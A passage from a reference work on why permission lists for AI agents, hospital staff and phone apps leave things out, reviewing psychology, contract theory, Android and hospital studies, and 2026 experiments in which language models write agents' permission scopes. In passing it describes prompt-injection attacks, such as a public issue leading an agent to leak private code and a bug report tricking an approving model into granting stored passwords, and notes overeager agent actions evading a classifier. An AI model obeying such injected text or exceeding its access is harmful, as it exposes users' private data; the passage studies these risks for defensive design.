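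Psychology, economics and artificial intelligence each have an explanation for why people leave things out of advance lists, and the evidence from hospitals and doors fits some of these explanations better than others.

### Imagining one smooth course of events

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). It is people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own projects even when they know that similar projects ran late. When planning, people focus on the details of the job in front of them and pay too little attention to how such jobs usually turn out.

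In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the time they had predicted. They had also predicted how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 49 days, a week less than the theses actually took on average.

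In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while making a prediction. They mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned past experience or possible problems. Reminding students of past assignments did little to correct their optimism. The optimism largely disappeared when they also had to describe how the new assignment could go the way earlier ones had.

A developer who writes a scope for an agent may make the same mistake. The developer imagines the agent fixing a failing build by reading the log, finding a bad line of code, changing it and opening a pull request, and lists a permission for each of those four steps. If the build is failing because the password for a private package server has expired, the agent can't fix it with those permissions.

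However, these experiments measured time. A thesis can take three weeks longer than planned because the writing goes slowly, even if the student never has to do anything unexpected. A task can also run very late without requiring any extra permissions, so we can infer little about how incomplete a list of permissions will be from how many days late a task runs.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, with a final category for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures in that final category. Others saw a version with several major causes removed. Judging by the first group's answers, they should have put about 47% in the final category, but they put only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

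This suggests that a short list can look complete to someone who knows the subject well. A manager who approves a list of six permissions will probably judge whether those six are reasonable, and may not notice that a seventh is missing. The experiment didn't involve permissions, though, and its participants weren't going to try to start the car afterwards, whereas a developer who runs the task will usually soon learn about the missing permission.

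The planning fallacy explains the hospital evidence less well. A hospital doesn't write its rules by imagining one patient's stay, and after a month in which 17% of views were exceptions, it has plenty of evidence about what usually happens. Optimism can't explain the Carnegie Mellon results either, because a program that counts past accesses can't be optimistic, and it still failed to predict 42% of the intended policy. The bias probably matters more when one person writes a scope for a single unfamiliar request, because there is less evidence to correct what that person imagines.

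If that is right, writing down the steps before the permissions would be a partial remedy. Kruger and Evans found in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004) that people who first broke a task into its parts gave longer and more realistic time estimates. Listing the steps might also help a developer remember that builds depend on outside servers, but it can't reveal a step the developer has never heard of.

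### Contracts with gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every circumstance that matters. In *Incomplete Contracts: Where Do We Stand?* (1999), Tirole describes the usual reasons. The parties may be unable to foresee some circumstances, they may find it too expensive to describe everything they can foresee, or a court may be unable to establish what happened. The first two reasons apply directly to permission lists.

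The cost of writing can leave large gaps even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a developer could prepare for 200 unlikely events, each with a 0.5% chance of happening during the task. Being unprepared for one of them costs £100, and working out and listing the permissions for it costs £1. Preparing for any one event saves only 50p on average, so it isn't worth £1, and the developer sensibly prepares for none. But if the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

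1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

The developer's list will therefore fail on 63% of such tasks, though adding to it would have wasted money. The threshold rule described earlier did not include any cost for listing permissions. When finding out what to list costs money, even a careful developer will leave some permissions out.

The writer can avoid listing permissions by granting everything. Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else and which the paper treats as ownership. When listing all the specific rights one side wants over an asset is too expensive, it may be better for that side to buy the residual rights. Giving an agent a classic GitHub token is roughly equivalent, because the developer no longer has to list what the agent may do in the repository, although the agent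 doesn't own it.

This explanation fits the Norwegian hospitals well. According to Hystad, the country's data protection authority reported in 2008 that organisations defended broad access by saying it would be too much work to find out what every user needed. They also argued that their logs gave patients enough privacy. Another hospital trust, Sørlandet, introduced finer rules in 2012 but ended up granting more access than it first intended. The software could not match every employee's way of working, and staff found the frequent exceptions cumbersome.

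When access rules are loose, someone has to review the accesses afterward. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) observes that hospitals often log access instead of preventing it because rules are hard to express and keep up to date. The University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week from a single records system, far too many to review by hand. The paper proposes using software to find a legitimate explanation for as many accesses as possible, so that people need to check only the rest.

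The Swedish audit also fits the economic explanation, though it doesn't show whether the obstacle was the cost of the analysis or a lack of interest in the result. The provider pays for the analysis, while patients bear most of the harm from broad access. A fine of 30 million kronor gives the provider a stronger financial reason to do the analysis and limit access. If hospitals that faced such fines then wrote lists that rarely needed exceptions, the earlier obstacle was mostly a lack of incentive. If they made a serious effort and staff still needed exceptions for 15% of records, it would look more like a problem of foresight.

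Some economists doubt that unforeseen events matter this much. Maskin and Tirole argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that people who can't describe future events may still be able to predict the range of gains and losses. They can then agree in advance on a procedure for filling in the details once events happen. The argument assumes very rational parties, but such a procedure offers a way around the problem. A hospital's original list of permissions will still be incomplete, but the hospital doesn't have to know which relative will ring if it has a good procedure for deciding, during the call, whether the nurse may open the record.

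Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They focus on the reward function, the formula that defines which outcomes count as good for an AI system. They argue that designers will leave gaps in it for much the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. An employee told to move boxes across a room understands not to knock over a vase on the way. People rely on such shared understanding, and on courts and social norms, to fill the gaps in contracts, and an AI system would need some way to fill the gaps in its reward function.

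Permission lists leave even less room for interpretation than contracts. A court might decide that a cleaning contract implies a right to use the lift, but an access token either includes a permission or doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument is about what an agent should do with the access it has. Even an agent that understood its owner's unstated wishes perfectly would get an error message if it needed a permission the owner had left out.

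### Conditions that nobody thinks to state

Incomplete-contract theory mostly concerns the cost of a long list. Artificial intelligence researchers had a related difficulty when they tried to list what must be true for an ordinary action to work. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy discussed the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a boat. If it is a rowing boat, the oars must be present, unbroken, and the right size for the rowlocks. However many conditions someone lists, another person can think of one more. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

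McCarthy's solution was to assume that things are normal unless there is evidence that they aren't. In a later notation of McCarthy's, the rule for a boat might be

Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → CanCross(x)

Under McCarthy's rule, a boat can cross the river unless it is abnormal. Circumscription means assuming that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Someone who knows only that there is a boat therefore concludes that it can cross, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that the boat leaks and that leaking boats are abnormal. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a valid conclusion, so McCarthy needed a different kind of reasoning.

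A permission list also describes the normal case. Reading the log and changing the code is normally enough to fix a build, and the developer doesn't list exceptions such as an expired package server password, a full disk, or a GitHub outage. But McCarthy's reasoner can revise its conclusion when it learns about the leak, while a fixed permission list stays the same when the agent learns that the password has expired.

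Still, permissions are easier to predict than actions, because countless things can go wrong but the GitHub connection in the earlier example has only about 40 tools. A build might fail for a thousand reasons, but the developer might need the same four tools for 950 of them. The developer then only has to predict whether the reason will be one of the other 50. This advantage largely disappears if permissions apply to individual resources. A hospital that grants access to one patient's record at a time has as many permissions to choose from as it has patients.

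Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) questions how far plans determine what people do. Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. They entered what they wanted to do, and the system chose a procedure and displayed the steps. It could detect when someone pressed a button or closed a cover, but not what they were saying or why they were confused. If they misunderstood an instruction, the system might carry on as though they were following its plan.

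Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource for action and does not control it. The best-known example in her book is a canoeist who stops above some rapids and decides to keep left, go between two rocks and then cross to the right. The plan puts the canoeist in a good position, but the canoeist then has to respond to the current, and nobody could have worked out every paddle stroke from the bank.

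Vera and Simon replied in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993) that a computer program can also take in new information and revise its plan as it goes. They were right, and modern agents do this. But the disagreement makes little practical difference for permission lists, because somebody has to write the scope before the new information arrives.

Hospital work largely fits Suchman's account. Hystad describes how a patient's diagnosis may change several times, with new tests and transfers, before doctors identify the real problem. Each result affects who needs the record next. The main conclusion of *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* is that access should follow care processes and adapt as they change, instead of depending only on where someone works.

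But the same hospitals show that people can plan some access well ahead. In an example from the Norwegian standard for patient records, a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up in a year and records which information it will require. That decision gives access to the different doctor who does the check-up. The surgeon can plan this a year ahead because the check-up is routine. If exceptions made up 17% of record views, the normal rules covered the other 83%, partly because they were broad. Suchman's account explains why some needs emerge only during the work, but it gives no estimate of how many.

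### New combinations of familiar steps

An unfamiliar task may consist entirely of familiar steps. Someone who has never asked an agent to fix a bug described in an issue may have asked it to summarise issues and to repair a build, and the new task uses parts of both. 40 tools can form 91,390 different sets of four, so an agent could need a new set every day for decades without needing a new tool.

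If most new tasks are like this, someone listing permissions could start from those that similar tasks have used. The logs that Sanders and Yue studied give this some support. After the first month, their average user added only about 100 new actions over the next 15 months, or roughly seven a month. That user performed about 65 distinct actions a month, so by a rough calculation about nine tenths of them were familiar.

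Seven new actions a month could interrupt many tasks or very few. If the user did 40 tasks that month and each new action fell in a different one, 18% of the tasks would have needed an action that wasn't on the earlier list. If all seven fell in a single task, such as a new project, the other 39 would have stayed within the list. Sanders and Yue counted actions, not tasks, so their published totals don't show which case is closer to what happened.

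A list made from past tasks can also be very broad. After 50 varied jobs, an agent may have used 35 of its 40 tools. Granting all 35 will probably cover the next job, but if that job needs only four, the precision is 11%. To narrow the list, its author must predict which familiar steps the new task will combine, which takes some of the foresight the method was meant to replace.

Familiar permissions can also be risky in a new combination, as in the attack on private repositories described earlier. If three past tasks each safely used a different one of the three permissions the attack required, that is poor evidence that one task with all three will be safe.

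### How to tell new combinations from new steps

A log that groups permissions by task would make the distinction measurable. Let N again be the set of permissions a task needed, and let U be the set of all permissions that earlier tasks used. If N is not contained in U, the task needed a new permission. If N is contained in U but no single earlier task used all of N, the task needed a new combination of permissions used before. Suppose the agent has done two jobs so far. It had to read issues and pull requests to summarise the open issues. To repair a build, it read the build log, read and changed the code, and opened a pull request.

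| Next task | Permissions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair another build | Read build log, read code, change code, open pull request | One earlier task covers it |
| Fix a bug described in an issue | Read issues, read code, change code, open pull request | New combination |
| Publish the repaired program | Read code, create release | New step |

Whether a task looks new depends on how finely the log describes permissions. A nurse who opens a new patient's record performs a familiar operation on an unfamiliar resource. If the log entry is only "read record", the task looks routine, but if the entry also identifies the patient, almost every task looks new. A useful study would report results at both levels of detail, because the person listing permissions can often foresee the operation without knowing the resource.

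The log can also help predict whether the next task will need a new permission. Suppose 30 of 200 logged tasks each used at least one permission that none of the other 199 used. If the next task is of the same general kind, it has about a 15% chance of needing a permission that isn't in the log, because any of the 200 tasks could equally well have come last, and 30 of them would then have needed a new permission. The estimate doesn't apply when the owner gives the agent a different kind of work. A researcher could test that case by leaving out all the tasks from one project, instead of a random selection, and checking how many of them used only permissions found in the rest of the log.

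The agents in such a study would need broad access, preferably to a copy of the real system where they could do no damage. An agent with narrow access might find another route or give up, and the log would then not show the permission it lacked. Because an agent may take a different route each time, researchers would also have to run each task several times and check whether the agent needed the access it used.

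To find out why people leave permissions out, researchers could give two groups of developers the same unfamiliar tasks and ask them to list the permissions each task needs. One group would see only the request, while the other would also see the steps a successful agent had taken, but not the permissions those steps required. If the second group's lists were nearly perfect, the first group's mistakes came mainly from not foreseeing the steps. If both groups left out the same permissions, the developers didn't know what each step required, and better documentation might help them more than better predictions of the steps.

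## Deciding at the moment of need

Someone who can't list a task's permissions in advance can wait until a program or a colleague tries to use one, and decide then. Norwegian hospitals did a version of this by letting staff open records that the normal rules didn't cover. ElRakaiby, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia argued in 2008 for making deferred decisions an ordinary part of access control, so that policy writers can leave some of a policy open until a request arrives.

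Waiting until an agent asks for a permission removes some of the guesswork. A developer doesn't have to predict that the agent will read the build log, for example, but still has to be there to answer the request and judge whether to allow it. Most research on these decisions is about people's own data, such as their location or text messages, so it tests how well rules match what people want rather than what a task needs. An agent's owner has to consider both, since a task can need a permission that the owner would refuse to give.

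### Location rules and home files

*Reflection or Action?* (Patil, Schlegel and colleagues, 2014) directly compared rules set in advance with decisions made on the spot. Each of the 35 participants named 16 people, four each from family, friends, colleagues and acquaintances, and wrote rules for the days and times when each group could see the participant's location. The system refused every request outside those times, and nobody could change the rules afterwards.

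For the next 15 days, the participants' phones simulated about five requests a day from the people they had named. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One group's phones asked whether to share the location and didn't mention the rules. The other group's phones reported what the rules had already done and asked whether that was right.

| Group | Rules refused, participant would share | Rules shared, participant would refuse | Total mismatch |
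|---|---|---|---|
| Chose whether to share (16 people) | 33% | 10% | 43% |
| Learned what the rules had done (19 people) | 32% | 51% | 83% |

Across both groups, nearly 65% of the 2,034 responses conflicted with the rules. The 43% is the better measure of how well the rules predicted people's choices, because that group actually made choices. It is still a poor result, since a coin toss would have conflicted 50% of the time.

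About three quarters of the mistakes in that group were under-grants, the opposite of the pattern in cloud roles. The difference makes sense because an over-grant would have harmed these people's own privacy. They also had to write a rule for everything they wanted to allow, while refusing took no effort.

Some of the mismatch came from the form of the rules. Participants could write rules about times but not places, so they couldn't let a friend see their location whenever the two of them were in neighbouring towns. One participant gave this as a reason for overriding a refusal. Another was becoming closer to the person who asked, and a third had parents on the way to drop something off. More kinds of rules might have helped in the first case, but they wouldn't have helped the third participant, who didn't know two weeks earlier that the parents were coming.

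Participants also rated how unusual their current location was for them. Among those who made their own choices, the rules were wrong for 37% or 38% of requests at each of the four lower ratings, but for 73% at places they called extremely unusual. Nearly all the extra mistakes were refusals of requests that the participant would have allowed. This fits the idea that advance rules do worst in unfamiliar situations, but the evidence is weak. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, the top rating had no significant effect on the number of mistakes, so a few people may account for most of the increase.

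The group that learned the results of its rules objected to far more sharing, although its members had written the same kind of rules. Patil and colleagues suspect that people react emotionally when they hear about a disclosure too late to stop it. The way a system presents a decision can change the answer a great deal, so an answer given on the spot isn't a perfect record of what someone wants either.

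In *Exploring reactive access control*, Mazurek, Klemperer and colleagues (2011) studied how people control access to files they share at home. In a reactive system, the owner can change the policy in response to a request that the system would otherwise refuse. Participants used a simulated version for a week and answered questions as requests came in. Their choices often depended on the situation in ways that are hard to write into ordinary rules. The researchers concluded that reactive decisions should be one of the ways people set policy at home, and that the method's clear disadvantages could probably be overcome. In interviews with 33 people in 15 households, summarised in IGERT's *Controlling access to digital content*, researchers also found that setting rules in advance was often not enough.

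In *The Effects of Introspection on Creating Privacy Policy*, Trudeau, Sinclair and Smith (2009) tested whether people write better privacy rules if they think about privacy first. They recruited 100 students at Dartmouth College. Half first answered 27 questions about their Facebook privacy settings, while the other half answered questions about how they had chosen their degree subject. All the students then looked at 20 invented profiles on a fictional social network, including an old boss, an uncle and someone from a party, and decided which of seven kinds of information each person could see.

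The students who had thought about privacy shared more. They said yes to 98.6 of the 140 questions on average, compared with 86.6 in the other group. The difference was largest for phone numbers, photos and videos, and almost zero for email addresses.

Trudeau and colleagues concluded that reflection had made the decisions worse. They took the idea from an experiment in which students who had to explain their ranking of five jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply ranked them. But there were no experts to say who should see a student's phone number, and sharing more isn't always a mistake. Participants in the location study, for example, mostly erred by sharing too little. The questionnaire had also asked students to imagine that Facebook's privacy controls were easy to use, which might have made sharing feel safer. Their experiment shows that a few minutes of preparation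 can change about a tenth of someone's answers, so two careful lists by the same person could easily differ.

### Why Android began asking later

Before Android introduced runtime prompts, users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions at installation or do without the app. Micinski, Votipka and colleagues write in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* (2017) that this changed because few people read or understood the list and many apps requested more permissions than they used. Users also saw the list before they had seen the app do anything, so they had little way to tell whether a request for location was for a map or for targeted advertising.

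In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how often people would have refused if the old system had let them. For a week, 36 people used modified phones that logged every use of a permission and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. Afterwards, the participants looked at some of the screenshots, learned what the app had accessed at that moment, and said whether they would have blocked it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. In about half of those cases, they thought the access had nothing to do with the app's purpose.

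Asking users for permission every time would be impractical. Apps accessed location data, text messages or browsing history about 213 times an hour per person. If the phone asked its user about even a tenth of these requests, it would interrupt them about every three minutes.

Android therefore asks once and reuses the answer, so answering a runtime prompt is still mostly an advance decision. The user sees the circumstances of the first access but has to predict those of all the others, which can be very different. About 75% of the requests in the 2015 study came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running. One participant was playing solitaire when the music app Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is.

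In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 people for an average of 32 days to find out how well the first answer holds up. Participants sometimes got a prompt on their phones to say whether they would have allowed something an app had just done, and they would have blocked 60% of these requests. This share is much higher than in the earlier study, but participants in that study answered from screenshots at the end of the week rather than during normal use.

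A policy that repeated each person's first answer matched 84% of their responses, while approval at installation matched only 25%. The 25% is puzzling because a system that allowed everything should have matched the 40% of responses that were approvals. The researchers may have calculated it from a different selection of responses, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even at 84%, about one access in six goes against the user's wishes without the user knowing.

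One reason is that people's concern about app permissions varies with where they are and what they are doing, as Wu, Logas and colleagues (2025) found when they questioned 44 people over four weeks. A decision that made sense at work could therefore be wrong at home.

Another reason is that people don't realise how much they are approving. Micinski and colleagues showed 961 people slideshows of an invented app, either a coffee-shop finder or a fitness tracker, and asked what data they thought it was using. 90% expected the app to use data after seeing someone tap a button that clearly needed it, but only 25% expected it when the app used data in the background with no sign on the screen.

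Each participant then saw a second slideshow of the same app. Seeing the app use the data after a tap didn't make people more likely to expect background use later. A permission prompt at that first tap didn't reliably change this, while a prompt when the app opened made people somewhat more likely to expect background use. The survey measured what people expected, and some might not have objected to the background use. But someone who taps "Import contacts" and then "Allow" has probably not thought about whether the app should read those contacts again next week. Micinski and colleagues recommend treating the tap as permission for that one use and asking separately about background use.

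That advice is hard to apply to an AI agent, because nearly all of its work happens in the background in this sense. A developer types one request, and the agent may then make 30 tool calls without further input. If the developer clicks "always allow" the first time the agent runs a command, that approval has the same weakness as Android's first-use prompt, and later commands may differ from the first much more than an app's later uses of the camera do.

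### What a 93% approval rate can hide

Coding agents can ask for permission before every risky step instead of only the first. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts.

A 93% approval rate could mean that nearly all of the requests were reasonable, or that users had stopped reading them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of which a careful reader would refuse. An attentive user refuses those 70 and approves the other 930. A user who approves 93% of requests without reading them also approves 930, but lets through about 65 of the 70 bad requests and stops only about five.

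In general, if b is the share of bad requests, g the share of good requests that the user approves and m the share of bad ones, the approval rate is

(1 − b) × g + b × m

The published figure gives the total but none of the three numbers behind it. The refusals don't reveal them either, because a developer might refuse a harmless command when the agent is trying to fix the wrong file. To measure m, a study has to include requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

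Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, did this for phone apps. In six of the situations in their survey, the app needed the permission to do what the user had just asked. In six others, the access had no apparent benefit or was unrelated to the app's purpose or the current situation. Participants approved 92% of the necessary requests and 45% of the unnecessary ones. If people answered an agent's prompts in the same way, and 5% of the requests were unnecessary, they would approve about 90% overall, which is close to Anthropic's figure, while still approving almost half of the unnecessary requests.

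The true rate for coding agents could be higher or lower. The survey used popular apps, which people may have trusted too readily, and participants faced no consequences for choosing badly. But they had also set aside half an hour to answer questions about permissions, whereas a developer waiting for a bug fix wants the agent to proceed.

Anthropic responded with "auto mode", which uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, to make many of these decisions for the user. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 overeager actions, ones that went beyond what the user had asked for, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

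Whether that is better than prompting depends on m. A user who reads everything carefully might miss fewer than 17% of overeager actions, while one who approves almost automatically would miss nearly all. Unlike most people, the classifier also reviews the fiftieth action of the day as carefully as the first. But if an agent attempts ten overeager actions and the classifier has a separate 17% chance of missing each, there is an 84% chance that at least one gets through. In practice the misses probably cluster, because a classifier that accepts one overeager action is likely to accept others of the same kind.

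Any reviewer who judges one action at a time can also miss a danger that comes from several actions combined. In the attack on private repositories described earlier, the agent read a public issue, read some private code and then published text. A user asked about each action separately might reasonably approve all three. To notice the danger at the third prompt, the user would have to remember what the first two had allowed the agent to read, and suspect that the text to be published contained some of it.

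### Letting a language model answer for the user

A classifier like Anthropic's applies much the same standard to everyone. Groschupp and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a language model could instead predict what a particular person would allow, which is a separate problem from predicting what a task needs. They recruited 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States, who each spent about eight minutes writing a "privacy statement" on what they were comfortable sharing and why. The participants then made a total of 14,682 decisions about whether well-known apps could use their camera, contacts, location and so on.

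The researchers first gave the same situations to six language models without any privacy statement. The models agreed with the majority of participants in 75% to 86% of situations. They matched individual decisions less often, with GPT-4o agreeing with 66.5% of them and Mistral Medium 3 with 67.4%. Newer models might judge the situations better, but a model that knows nothing about the user has to give everyone the same answer, and people disagreed a lot. Only four of the 15 situations that the researchers considered a matter of personal preference produced a majority of more than 75%.

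Adding the privacy statement raised agreement to 70.4% for GPT-4o and 69.9% for Mistral. That is a small gain, given that people wrote their statements and made their decisions within the same half hour. A privacy statement is also a set of rules written in advance, though in ordinary prose, and these statements evidently left out much of what determined people's choices.

The statement's effect varied widely around the average, improving agreement by over 50 percentage points for some people and reducing it by as much as 33 for others. The researchers examined the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had strong, simple views, such as approving whatever an app asks for, and acted on them. Some of those who lost had written a permissive statement and then refused many requests, or a restrictive one and then approved many.

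Past decisions may be a better guide than stated principles. The 2017 Android study by Wijesekera and colleagues also built a classifier, which learned from each person's earlier answers, what was on the screen, and habits such as how the person locked the phone. It prompted the user when its confidence was low. It matched about 95% of responses and needed fewer prompts than Android's method. This was an easier problem because the same apps kept making the same requests, and repeating the first answer already matched 84%. When Groschupp and colleagues gave their model eight of a person's own decisions as examples, its match with the person's other decisions did not improve.

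Agreement with the user isn't always desirable, since participants approved many unnecessary requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six kinds of unnecessary request, while the majority of participants refused only four. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. According to the researchers, some models approved requests because of a plausible-sounding reason, such as a booking app needing to know where its user is.

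The researchers also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions and the reasons it gave. Where the model had contradicted them, participants came to agree with it 49% of the time. They accepted 60% of its decisions when it refused something they had allowed outright, but only 27% when it allowed something they had refused. The model may have pointed out facts they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their data.

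A cautious system could let the model decide only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user. At one setting that Groschupp and colleagues recommend for security, the model decided 64% of cases and never allowed anything the user would have refused. But it seems to have done this by making all of its usual refusals and almost no approvals. The setting required the model to be 100% confident to allow a request but only 50% confident to refuse one, and when there was no confidence requirement, the model refused about 64% of all requests.

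A system that approves nothing can't approve anything by mistake, but the user would still have to answer a prompt for nearly every request that went ahead. In 30% of its decisions, the model would refuse something the user wanted to allow, and each of those refusals could stop an agent's task. A less strict setting would approve more requests automatically, including some the user would have refused.

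Groschupp and colleagues suggest that a model might do better with agents than with phone apps, because it could read the user's whole request instead of only an app's name and a short description of the situation. But an agent also reads text by strangers, and they assumed that nobody would try to trick the model. A bug report on GitHub could claim that the fix requires the project's stored passwords, and the model that approves permissions might grant access to them. The models' training data also included a lot about these popular apps. It would include much less about a tool that one company had built for its own staff, where a request to "sync the ledger" could mean reading one file or overwriting the accounts.

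## Letting a model write the scope

Before an agent starts a task, a model could read the task and write the whole list of permissions, instead of answering the agent's requests one at a time. Several research groups tried this in 2026. Their experiments test advance lists more directly than the Android and cloud studies do, because the model gets a new task each time and has no finished program or log to consult.

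### Listing the files a terminal task needs

AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks by Yan and colleagues, shows a model an instruction and the computer's files. The model must then list which files an agent may read, write or execute. Programs check whether the task can succeed with those permissions and whether attacks can succeed too.

Frontier models often left out permissions that the chain of commands required while also granting access that was sensitive or that the task never used. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous addresses only one of these errors. Suppose an agent has to change a program's version number and run its tests. A model might let it read the whole project folder, including a file of passwords, but omit permission for the tests to write a temporary report somewhere else. Telling the model to be stricter may remove access to the passwords but won't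 allow the report, while telling it to be more generous may allow the report but leaves the passwords exposed.

Giving the models more time to reason did not solve the problem. Each model failed more consistently in its own way. Some wrote broad lists that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote lists too narrow for the task to succeed. Yan and colleagues attribute these failures to the models having to find every permission the task needs and reject all others in a single answer.

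Their remedy separates the two jobs. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists every permission those steps might need. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and whether it exposes anything sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. The first step resembles the advice to break a job into parts before estimating how long it will take, and has the same weakness. If the simulation leaves out the fact that the tests write a report, the list will lack the permission to write it, and the second step won't add it because it checks only what is already listed.

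Models do much better when they can choose from complete lists. Xu showed six frontier models several sets of permissions for each task, all of them sufficient and some larger than necessary, and asked for the one that granted the least extra access. In 99.0% of 1,708 choices, the models picked a set that contained no smaller sufficient set. They were worse at choosing among these minimal sets. In 22.1% of choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one.

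Xu used ready-made options because a model that writes its own request can also ask for too little or name a permission that doesn't exist. The tasks came from Microsoft's permission tables rather than a terminal, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that models can recognise an excessive list fairly reliably and that working out what the list must include is harder.

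A model that writes a scope for another agent also has to predict the agent's route, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction alone does not determine it.

### Fifteen office permissions

Office work offers a simpler test, with fewer permissions and no need to name individual files. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses 600 requests that employees of an invented software company might send to an agent. A language model wrote the requests from a description of the company, without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate call, a language model labelled each request with the permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading the database, posting on Slack or sending email outside the company. Most requests needed two to four.

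*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 500 of the requests for training and 100 for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, received a description of the permissions and six worked examples. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, learned from all 500 training requests. A third method relied only on which words and word pairs appeared in the request.

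| Method | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant | Average precision per permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% | 77% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 84% |

Haiku listed every permission on the label for 89 of the 100 tasks, which is a good result for a first attempt at an unfamiliar request, but these tasks needed few permissions. If a typical task needed three and Haiku's omissions were independent, it listed each needed permission about 96% of the time, because 0.96³ is roughly 0.89. At that rate, it would list every permission for a task that needs 20 only about 46% of the time.

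Granting permissions more freely would barely have helped. Each method gave every permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions needed higher scores to be granted. For Haiku in the table, the cut-offs were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for high, medium and low risk. Lowering all three by 0.2 gave only one more task everything it needed, while Haiku's average precision fell from 84% to 70%. In nearly all the tasks that lacked a permission, Haiku had scored at least one needed permission below even the looser cut-offs. The threshold rule from earlier in this reference depends on the writer knowing roughly how likely each permission is to be needed, so it will still leave out a permission if the writer badly underestimates that likelihood.

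Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave out a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 90%. No method met both conditions at any of the six settings tried.

Three permissions, for reading the database, email and the company's internal wiki, made up 58% of RoBERTa's over-grants, so a company could deal with many of them by writing special rules for those three. RoBERTa's omissions were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions. When Noyan simulated a fixed list of approved uses for external email, the share of tasks with an omission fell only from 21% to 18%.

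The labels were themselves a model's predictions, and nobody ran the tasks to check them. Noyan reviewed a sample and found that most of the remaining mistakes in the labels were omissions, so some of the over-grants counted against Haiku may have been permissions the task needed.

The requests also left out an important difficulty, since Noyan assumed that a task's needs would not grow during the work. In Noyan's example of how they can, an agent investigating an alert may seem to need only the support ticket, but the ticket may lead it to some code, which it may then have to run to reproduce the fault. A model that sees only the opening request would have to guess which tasks will need the extra permissions or grant them to every such task.

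Noyan's invented requests also helped test existing lists. Each department had a maximum set of permissions derived from the company's written policy, and in 46 cases, all plausible, a request needed something outside its department's set. For example, the engineering, security and data departments could not read email, and finance could not use the issue tracker. Noyan expanded some of the sets and rewrote parts of the policy, which also changed what the model wrote, and a new batch of requests produced only three such cases. A company could check its own lists this way before employees run into the gaps, though it would miss any need that the model's requests didn't include.

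### Writing scopes for other agents

Some agents already write scopes. A main agent may split a job among other agents (subagents) and decide which tools and files each one can use. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested 12 models on this in 41 scenarios. Every model's precision for files and folders was below 50%, meaning that more than half of the file and folder access it granted was unnecessary.

Training models on records of successful work can make their permission lists worse. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that such a record, like a cloud log, shows what a subagent opened, not what it needed. The paper compares several kinds of training data on the ClawArena-Team tasks, using the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

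| Added training data | Precision for tools | Precision for files and folders | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Records of agents working together | 55.2% | 22.4% | 48.1% |
| Records of tool use | 42.3% | 24.1% | 46.5% |
| Tasks built from written procedures | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |

Training on the two ordinary kinds of record made the model slightly better at finishing tasks but worse at limiting access, while training on the last kind improved both. To produce that last kind, the researchers had a model turn agent skills, which are written instructions for a kind of job, into concrete tasks, each with a list of steps and the tools and files each step needed. An agent then assigned the steps to subagents and gave each one the access its step required, and another model discarded the faulty runs. The researchers removed the lists of steps before training,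 so the model had to infer what each subagent needed from the task.

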